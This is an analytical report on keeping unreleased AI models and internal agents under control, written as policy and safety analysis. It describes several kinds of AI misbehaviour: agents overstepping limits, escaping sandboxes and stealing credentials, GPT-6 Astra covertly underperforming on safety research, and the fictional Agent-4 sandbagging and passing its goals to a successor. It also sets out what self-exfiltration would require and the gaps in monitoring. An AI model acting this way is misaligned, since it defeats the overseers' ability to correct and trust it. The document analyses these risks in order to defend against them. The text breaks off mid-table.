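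The proof is sound, but it covers only task performance and leaves out the harm from accidents. A company that would lose its business after one bad action might sensibly prefer the slower system. Many of Gwern's examples also involve actions within the computation or the training process, such as choosing training examples or deciding which part of a text to attend to. A developer can allow those actions without giving the model a bank password. Some critics add that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed text in pretraining, which involves no actions in the world.

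The past decade has mostly supported Gwern's argument. The leading companies sell agents, customers want them, and reinforcement learning has driven some of the recent gains in ability. The critics still have a point about pretraining, but it helps a cautious developer less than one might hope, because the companies turn the pretrained model into an agent.

*Tools want to become agents* adds a simpler argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the most useful of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work. The AI doesn't have to trick anyone to recommend this. If an engineer asks an advice-only model how to finish a project by Friday, its honest answer may be that it should have access to the code.

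Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disaster could slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". A single company that refuses to grant autonomy is therefore at a commercial disadvantage, which grows with each stronger model. A rule that also binds all its competitors would remove much of the commercial pressure, but staff would still be tempted to let the model do a task that would take them 3 hours of clicking.

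### Scientist AI and partial autonomy

Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the pressure by building a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each one is. Its inference machine then weighs those theories to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer. Today's models are trained partly to imitate what people write and to give answers that people approve of. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write what they do, so it could describe a liar's behaviour without adopting it.

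The design is also meant to stop the system from influencing the world through its answers. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might itself change the result. To prevent this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect.

The Scientist AI's most practical use may be to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a given harm, and software blocks the action if the probability is too high. If a company tolerates a 0.1% chance of losing customers' data and the estimate for some command is 2%, the software blocks the command. In the billing example, this could replace most of the engineer's approvals with much faster automatic checks, which would answer Gwern's economic argument fairly well. It works only if the estimates are accurate, including for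 actions unlike any the system has encountered.

Bengio and colleagues argue that extra computing power would make a Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They say current models, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing. But the guarantee for a Scientist AI holds only in the limit, and they accept that reaching that limit could take enormous resources. They also don't claim that the design would win in an open market, where companies and countries are competing to build agents. They think global coordination is the only way out of this competition, and that a safe and useful alternative might make coordination easier to achieve.

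Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. None of the leading models of late 2026 is a Scientist AI, so the claim that one could match agents at scientific work is still unproven. Developers can't yet choose this design in place of their existing models.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risks to people. They oppose developing systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on what the people involved do. A few months later, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argued against full autonomy.

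That definition depends mostly on the words "beyond predefined constraints." Coding agents now routinely write and run their own code, which the rule permits as long as a sandbox confines them. When OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, they met the definition of a fully autonomous system, although nobody had decided to develop one. A company that adopts Mitchell's rule therefore has to show that its constraints hold, not just state in a policy document that they exist. The rule also doesn't specify how many people should check how much, and the costs in the billing example differed most on this point.

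### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report provides the broadest outside evidence on what agents could do inside AI companies. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 and the four companies that gave METR access to their best internal models: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could also read the models' raw written reasoning and learned how each company monitored its agents.

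METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

The agents had considerable means, since they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In a test called MirrorCode, for example, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would need.

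The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but it varied in quality and sometimes failed.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR was judging what the agents could have done, and did not say that they had done it.

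A small rogue deployment might consist of a few extra agents running on a research project's unused computing time. In a company that runs 10,000 agents, nobody would notice the 0.2% that 20 more would add to the bill. The company would have a better chance of finding them if it regularly matched every running agent to a named person and an approved task, and stopped any it couldn't match. This is routine bookkeeping, and it would also check how agents use their permission to start other agents.

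METR acknowledges several limits of the pilot. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR disclosed this only where it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It resisted redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relations with them.

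These terms probably made the report less critical of individual companies. They are less likely to have changed the main conclusion, since the companies had no right to approve the final text and METR stands by it. But readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies controls its agents worst.

The report's age is a bigger reason for caution. Its finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust describes models that the companies have since replaced, and METR itself expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. At the rate METR estimated in November, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have grown about fivefold between the middle of March and early December. Stealth and strategic judgement may have improved more slowly or more quickly.

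### Reviews since the pilot

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round by early December. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports are more recent but narrower.

This series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version for this review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

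Anthropic's August 2026 report goes further and includes an argument about misalignment, focused on Mythos 5 and a second model it calls only "Model 2". Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It adds that its safeguards would probably stop most of the catastrophic harm that might remain. It lists several ways it could be wrong, including stronger covert abilities than it believes, sudden changes as models grow, and models that recognise tests more often than it thinks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic chose to disclose and called some of it "rather alarming".

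In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed minor wording but none of their conclusions.

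A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether a sandbox works or whether staff review the code that agents write, because the reviewers have only the company's description. The older pilot is therefore stronger evidence, in one respect, of whether a developer controls its agents, since METR handled the models itself and the companies had no veto. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because after engaging them Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. METR has since had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the same report, on the automation of AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

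### What self-exfiltration would require

A developer can shut down a rogue deployment on its own computers once it discovers it. The developer would lose that option if the model self-exfiltrated, meaning it copied itself to hardware outside the developer's control and kept running there. To do this, the model would need access to its weights, a way to get them out, and somewhere to run.

Agents don't normally have access to their own weights. An agent's software sends text to a server and gets text back, much as a customer's does, while the weights stay on the server. The exceptions are agents that work on the servers or on training jobs, which may need to move or open saved checkpoints. A developer can give such an agent a small practice model and have a person run the finished code on the real one.

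A model's weights are a very large file, so a strict limit on outgoing data can make copying them out take years. The limit has to cover every connection out of the building, because an agent could bypass it through any connection left uncovered.

Hardware is the least discussed of the three requirements. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take 15 of them. Two standard servers with eight chips each would be enough to run the model. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, they would cost about $35,000 a month. A model that had compressed its weights to a quarter of their size could run on four chips, with some loss of ability. It would still need money or stolen accounts to pay for them, and a cloud company that didn't check its customers' identities. These sums are small for a criminal group,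 and perhaps for an agent that can earn or steal money online.

Self-exfiltration requires all three conditions at once, so a developer can prevent it by reliably blocking any one of them. The developer should still try to block all three, because safeguards fail. An agent could also cause trouble outside the developer's systems without taking its weights with it. With a stolen key to the developer's service, the agent's software could run elsewhere and send requests back to the original model. The developer could stop this by cancelling the key.

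There seems to be no public record of a model copying its own weights out of a leading AI company. But in the incidents of summer 2026, agents obtained some of what they would need to do so. They reached the internet from places that should have had no connection, and they stole credentials. Of the three barriers, the one blocking the route out therefore looks weakest. There is much less public evidence about how well companies keep agents away from weights, or whether an agent could rent and run its own servers for long without someone noticing. METR found in early 2026 that agents were weak at stealth, which suggests that an escaped model would have struggled to stay hidden then, but that may no longer be true.

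A developer should choose which permissions to experiment with by how hard a mistake would be to undo. If an agent misuses a key or starts too many copies of itself, the developer can cancel the key, stop the copies, and learn from the mistake before training a stronger model. It can't take back weights that are running on someone else's computers, so access to the weights is a poor permission to grant on trial.

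## Limiting the model's use in AI research

A developer can keep an agent away from its own weights and still have it help build the next model. Automated AI research, which means using AI models to develop stronger ones, is probably an AI company's most valuable use for an unreleased model. A capability that a company withholds therefore rarely goes unused, because staff are using it to build a stronger model.

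### How each model brings the next one forward

A model can write and repair the software that runs training, where a single fault may waste days on thousands of chips. It can also turn researchers' ideas into experiments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI help they now test far more. The model can produce training material as well, for example by writing practice problems for reinforcement learning and scoring the answers. All of this makes the next model stronger or gets it finished sooner, and staff then give that model a larger share of the same work.

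Suppose a new model takes four months of research followed by a two-month training run, and each finished model doubles the speed of the research. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Speed of research work | Research work | Training run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Second | 2 times | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Third | 4 times | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
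| Fourth | 8 times | 2 weeks | 2 months | 2.5 months |

The company has its fourth model after 15.5 months, instead of the 24 it would have needed without help from its own models. The training run never gets shorter, though, so its share of the time per model grows from a third to four-fifths. Even if research were instant, each model would take two months. Real research has other limits, because experiments need computers as well as ideas and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. How much these limits slow progress is disputed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months.

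A ban on release would not change any number in the table, because none of the steps involves a customer. It might speed up research for a while, since computers that aren't serving customers are free for research, as Sutskever argued about his own company. The main constraint would be money, since a company that sold nothing new would eventually struggle to pay for the next training run.

### How a six-month delay becomes an 18-month gap

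Call the speed of progress before AI gave much help the ordinary pace. If a company releases each model some months after finishing it, its internal models keep improving during the wait, so:

gap = length of the delay × internal pace

If internal research runs at three times the ordinary pace, a six-month delay opens a gap of 6 × 3 = 18 months of ordinary progress.

| Internal pace | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
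|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |

A company working at three times the ordinary pace would have to cut its delay to two months to keep the gap at six months of ordinary progress. The gap grows further if the pace rises during the delay. A company that starts at twice the ordinary pace and speeds up steadily to four times over six months ends up about 17 months ahead, compared with 12 if its pace had stayed the same. A rule that fixes the delay in calendar months therefore lets the gap widen as research speeds up, which leaves the public and governments less prepared for what comes next.

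### How a model could pass on its goals

A model that helps build its successor may also influence what the successor tries to do. The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, the leading AI company uses each model internally to build the next. By the time it has built Agent-4, AI does most of the research, including research on keeping AI under control. Training gave Agent-4 different goals from the company's. When the company asks it to make Agent-5 follow the company's rules, Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. It also deliberately does poor work on research that might expose it. Staff become suspicious partly because adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back. In one of the two endings, the company continues anyway,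 and Agent-5 adopts Agent-4's goals.

A misaligned model could pass its preferences on to its successor only if it had real influence over the training and its supervisors missed what it did. It could exert that influence through any of the work it does for its successor. If it scores answers, for example, it could give slightly higher marks to those that match its own preferences, and over millions of answers the successor would learn those preferences too. It could also weaken the tests that look for misalignment.

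The model could do this without planning to. If it habitually cuts corners, it may write practice problems whose checks are easy to cheat, and a successor trained on them will learn to cheat. That seems more likely than Agent-4's plot, and a developer could overlook it for longer because nobody would be hiding anything.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how likely it is. There appears to be no public case of a model deliberately giving a successor goals its developer didn't want. People also still do, or closely direct, the most important parts of the training. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts entirely by itself,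 although researchers described "signs of life". A developer has the best chance of catching inherited goals while people still do or direct this work. Withholding the model from the public doesn't help, and it excludes outsiders who might have noticed an odd habit shared by two generations of models.

### Measuring how much the models speed up research

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote it. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company may have counted differently the second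 time. But research is very unlikely to have become five times faster in one quarter, so the volume of code mostly shows how widely staff use the model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than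 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness. The scale may also explain part of the steep rise, because a modest improvement looks like a huge jump if it moves many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". A company could also automate a quarter of its tasks without speeding up much if the slowest steps were in the other three-quarters.

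METR's assessment is better evidence because METR looked at how fast the models improved. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

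The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this lower figure may have arisen because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

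Including unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the data from internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Either way, someone tracking only releases could have missed the lasting acceleration, and a longer release delay would have hidden it for longer.

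METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original. Anthropic would fall back to roughly that pace if it stopped using AI in its research and its staff could return to their old methods at once.

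A doubled pace of progress implies that researchers' work has sped up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much more. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing for training. Suppose methods normally supply 0.6 of each year's progress and computing 0.4 (the split is invented). If computing still supplies 0.4 but total progress has doubled to 2, methods must supply 1.6, so they are improving about 2.7 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments hasn't grown faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about seven times. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine. She then raises the estimate to about ten,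 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12 times in informal polls, but they voted with emoji, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing matter equally. But if the estimate is even roughly right, researchers banned from using models in their research would each lose most of what they now get done in a day, and many would be tempted to ignore the ban.

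Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on these estimates. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August the company said publicly that its research had sped up significantly but was not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its review of the report, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

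Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company can argue for a long time about whether it has reached 2. Before it gets close, it should choose which measure to use and what it will do when that measure reaches 2. It also shouldn't wait for full automation before acting. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work. METR also found that the staff survey behind the report provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

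### Task length and pretraining loss

METR's task-length results come from public models, so they probably understate what staff can delegate to an internal one. Task lengths rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, which means that a researcher can give an agent several days of engineering at once. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. Because those tasks have checkable answers, the results are weaker evidence about whether a model can choose experiments worth running. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers.

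In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed using it as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the models' loss on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so an improvement that used to take about seven years now takes one.

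The figures don't show whether AI systems doing research caused the fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem it applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If that is correct, the fall should slow as OpenAI runs out of saved-up improvements, whereas a fall driven by AI systems' research might continue or steepen. Another year of data would help show which explanation is right.

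Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, loss has shown a sharp break that broader indexes haven't. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR staff tentatively attribute this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output when working on a problem.

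Overall, the evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up is fairly good. AI is more likely than not the main cause, though the evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI's pretraining has clearly sped up, but the cause is uncertain.

### Four rules on research use

A developer that wants to slow this feedback could ban the use of its models in AI research, allow it only for safety research, cap research speed or computing power, or release each model publicly before using it for research. These rules have very different effects on the hypothetical company that needed 15.5 months for four models.

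| Rule | Time to build four models |
|---|---|
| No rule | 15.5 months |
| No use in AI research | 24 months |
| Safety research only | 24 months, if none of the work speeds up training |
| Speed cap: at least four months between models | 18 months |
| Computing cap: training runs take twice as long | 23.5 months |
| Research use only after release, one month after each model is finished | 17 months |

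A complete ban on research use slows the company most. It has to cover every model that helps, including those already on sale. If staff could still use the first model in the example but nothing newer, each later model would take four months and the whole series 18, so an exemption for older models would give back two-thirds of the time saved. (The company would also need to ban its staff from using competitors' models.)

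Code volume is a poor measure of productivity but could be a good way to detect a breach. If a company says its researchers work without AI and each engineer still merges eight times as much code as in 2024, somebody is using a model. The company can also record which project each request belongs to, and repeat Anthropic's survey of tasks to see whether the share led by AI has dropped to zero. Small breaches would be harder to spot, because a researcher can paste a question into an ordinary chat window and describe it as something else. Anthropic's monitoring software already flags around 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and only about 50 of them go to a human reviewer, so the company would need far more reviewers to catch such breaches by reading transcripts.

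### Could the model do only safety research?

Restricting the model to safety research is more appealing because it would use the strongest models on the problem that makes people want to withhold them. How well it works depends on whether the models are good at safety research and do it honestly.

AI models are good at some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents could test each idea against a score, and nobody has a reliable score for whether a model smarter than its supervisors is deceiving them.

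The models seem much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, also from August, asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would reach 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model's advantage over guessing is uncertain. Stronger general ability hasn't brought better judgement, at least on this test. When Sarah Wang reran it in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

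OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, raises a more serious problem. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no difference. GPT-6 Astra did not disclose its worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

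This resembles what Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, but the motive appears different. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The result therefore isn't evidence of a plot to protect a successor, but it still counts against a safety-only rule, because the company would be assigning the model the one kind of work at which it had secretly performed worse. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so the gap may be larger in the next model.

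The best use of the rule is probably to let models work on safety problems whose results can be checked, while people choose the problems and judge any work that can't be scored. The developer should also copy OpenAI's test and regularly give the model the same task under both descriptions. A difference in the results would reveal hidden underperformance without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

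A breach of the safety-only rule would be hard to detect, since the same work can improve both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a tool for finding faults in training data helps every later training run. A team could also quickly relabel its project as safety work. Tracing where the results are used would be more informative than checking labels. If most code from "safety" projects ends up in the next model's training run, the label is weak evidence that the rule is being followed.

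The amount of computing power a project uses can also help show whether it is safety research. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a safety project that used as much would warrant inspection. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A developer that adopts this rule should commit to the check in advance.

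### Capping speed or computing power

A cap on computing power is easier to verify than a rule about the purpose of research, because chips, electricity and data centres are hard to hide. In the hypothetical example, the cap also becomes more effective as AI takes over the research, because the training run makes up most of the remaining time.

Better methods can offset a cap on computing, however. Faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so a cap that let computing keep growing at its old rate would not have prevented any of that acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar remark that much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. To work for long, the cap would have to be well below current use and come down as methods improve. It should also cover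 the computers that run research agents, which the company can count from the same billing records.

A cap on the speed of progress would limit the right thing, but it requires a reliable way to measure that speed. If the cap were 1.5 times the ordinary pace, Anthropic could cite the low end of METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 to claim it was well within the limit, while a critic could cite the high end to say it was going almost twice as fast as allowed. Limits on pretraining loss would be more precise, but a company could comply with one and still improve its models through reinforcement learning. A minimum interval between models is cruder but much easier to check. The company would have to define a new model by when staff first use it, because otherwise it could avoid the limit by calling each successor an update.

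### Releasing before research use

Under the last rule, staff may not use a model for AI research until the public can use it. This barely slows the feedback, adding only 1.5 months to the example, but it stops the company from building several generations on models that nobody outside has tried. The rule would have made a real difference for Mythos Preview, which staff began using in February 2026, 15 weeks before the public got a model of the same class. At twice the ordinary pace, 15 weeks brings about seven months of ordinary progress.

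The rule gives competitors the same research tool, which might speed up the whole industry. It also gives the company a strong reason to release a dangerous model early, because every week of extra testing would delay its own research. The rule is therefore a poor fit for models whose public release would do serious harm, which are also the models people most want to keep out of research. If the company releases a filtered version of Fable 5 that refuses dangerous hacking requests, it also has to decide whether that release entitles staff to use the unfiltered model for research.

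This rule is the easiest to check. The release date is public, so an inspector needs only the date when researchers got access and the records of what they used the model for. Companies can supply access dates, since METR obtained the dates when most Anthropic employees first got each model. The most likely way around the rule is to release a weaker version and keep a better one from the same training run. dprkay thinks two of the internal models in METR's data may be sister versions of public ones. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the difference looks small so far. An inspector could run the same tests on the public and internal versions and ask about any larger gap.

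Only a complete ban on research use would reliably stop a model from passing its goals to a successor. A company that caps its computing, releases first, or does "safety" work on the next model's behaviour can still have its newest model write and score the next one's training material. A narrower rule could reduce that risk by requiring people to approve any change the newest model makes to its successor's training, and a different model, which the company has studied for longer, to score a sample of the answers the newest model scored. If the two sets of scores begin to differ in a consistent direction, staff should find out why before continuing the run. The company should also record which person or model produced each batch of training data and each change to the code. A batch with no recorded origin, or one attributed to the newest model without a recorded approval, would then show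 that somebody had broken the rule.

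## Checking the people who control an unreleased model

People have to enforce every limit on an unreleased model, from who may use it to what it may do in research, and some of those people may have the most to gain from breaking the limits. Withholding a model reduces misuse by the public, but it also leaves a small group with a capability that nobody else has, and that perhaps nobody else knows about, which makes misuse by insiders more serious.

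### How insiders could exploit a model nobody else has

In the simplest cases, an employee who can use a strong hacking model without its filters could read a rival's email, steal money, or find embarrassing information about an official. The victims could not have prepared, because they wouldn't have known that such a model existed.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two larger dangers. One is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming model for AI research, and the model gathers computing power and access while helping to build its successors. The other is that a company that automates its own research may pull so far ahead that competitors can't catch up, even if the model does exactly what it is told. Because this happens in-house, the company could become too powerful for democratic institutions to control before anyone outside notices. Apollo Research expects companies to reduce outside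 access for competitive reasons, and to use some of their best models internally without ever releasing them.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need their cooperation. Someone could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everybody, then wait for the army or the government to adopt it. Or senior people in an AI project or a government could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and build up power until they could stage a coup.

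Withholding a model creates this kind of exclusive access. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to find, because outside researchers can't test the model.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be reported. In a hypothetical plot that needs 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If AI does the work of 17 of them, only three people know, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

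There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. There appears to be no public case of insiders using an unreleased model to seize power. A plotter would need a lasting lead, but OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test within 11 weeks. An AI company also has no army and depends on a state for electricity, courts and often chips. However, faster research could make leads longer, and government control of a model may only change who can abuse it. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters.

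Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders. A more practical objection to this is that every new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. But projects wouldn't have to give the public access. Sharing with a legislature's technical staff, a national auditor and a few rival companies would be enough to end a project's exclusive access, and these users could watch one another.

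Checks on insiders help against misaligned AI as well as human plotters. A plotter who replaces human helpers with AI loses the people most likely to notice that the AI has goals of its own, so a model that seems to obey the plotter may not be under anyone's control.

### What checks inside a company would catch

A company has four main ways to catch people who misuse its unreleased models, such as an executive who asks one to break into a regulator's email, or three engineers who secretly train the next one to favour the chief executive.

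The company can record every use of the model under a named person and keep a copy of the log that nobody in management can delete. The log would capture the executive's request, but somebody still has to read it. Anthropic's reviewers see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts its software flags, so they should look first at senior staff and at anyone using the model without filters. The log would miss a copy of the model running on an unlogged server, but the company could find that copy by comparing the log with its computing bills.

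A developer can require several people to approve risky uses of the model. If 5% of staff would approve anything, two approvers chosen at random would both do so only 0.25% of the time. If the chief executive picks the approvers, the rule provides almost no protection. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends access levels based on need, with a dedicated team and an oversight board to enforce them. The board would need the power to refuse the chief executive.

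Independent auditors can catch problems that everyone inside a company has agreed to overlook. In May 2026, for example, METR found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Auditors could test a model for secret loyalties by giving it pairs of requests that differ only in whom they benefit. This test would probably miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase, so auditors should also check the records of where the training data came from.

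Whistleblowers can report things that leave no record, such as a spoken order or pressure on an approver. They need protection from dismissal and a way to reach a regulator without going through their managers. They also have to be present to see the misconduct. If the company required eight people to take part in sensitive training work instead of three, the chance of a report in the earlier example would rise from 27% to 57%.

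### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice already cover some internal use of AI models. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

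| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
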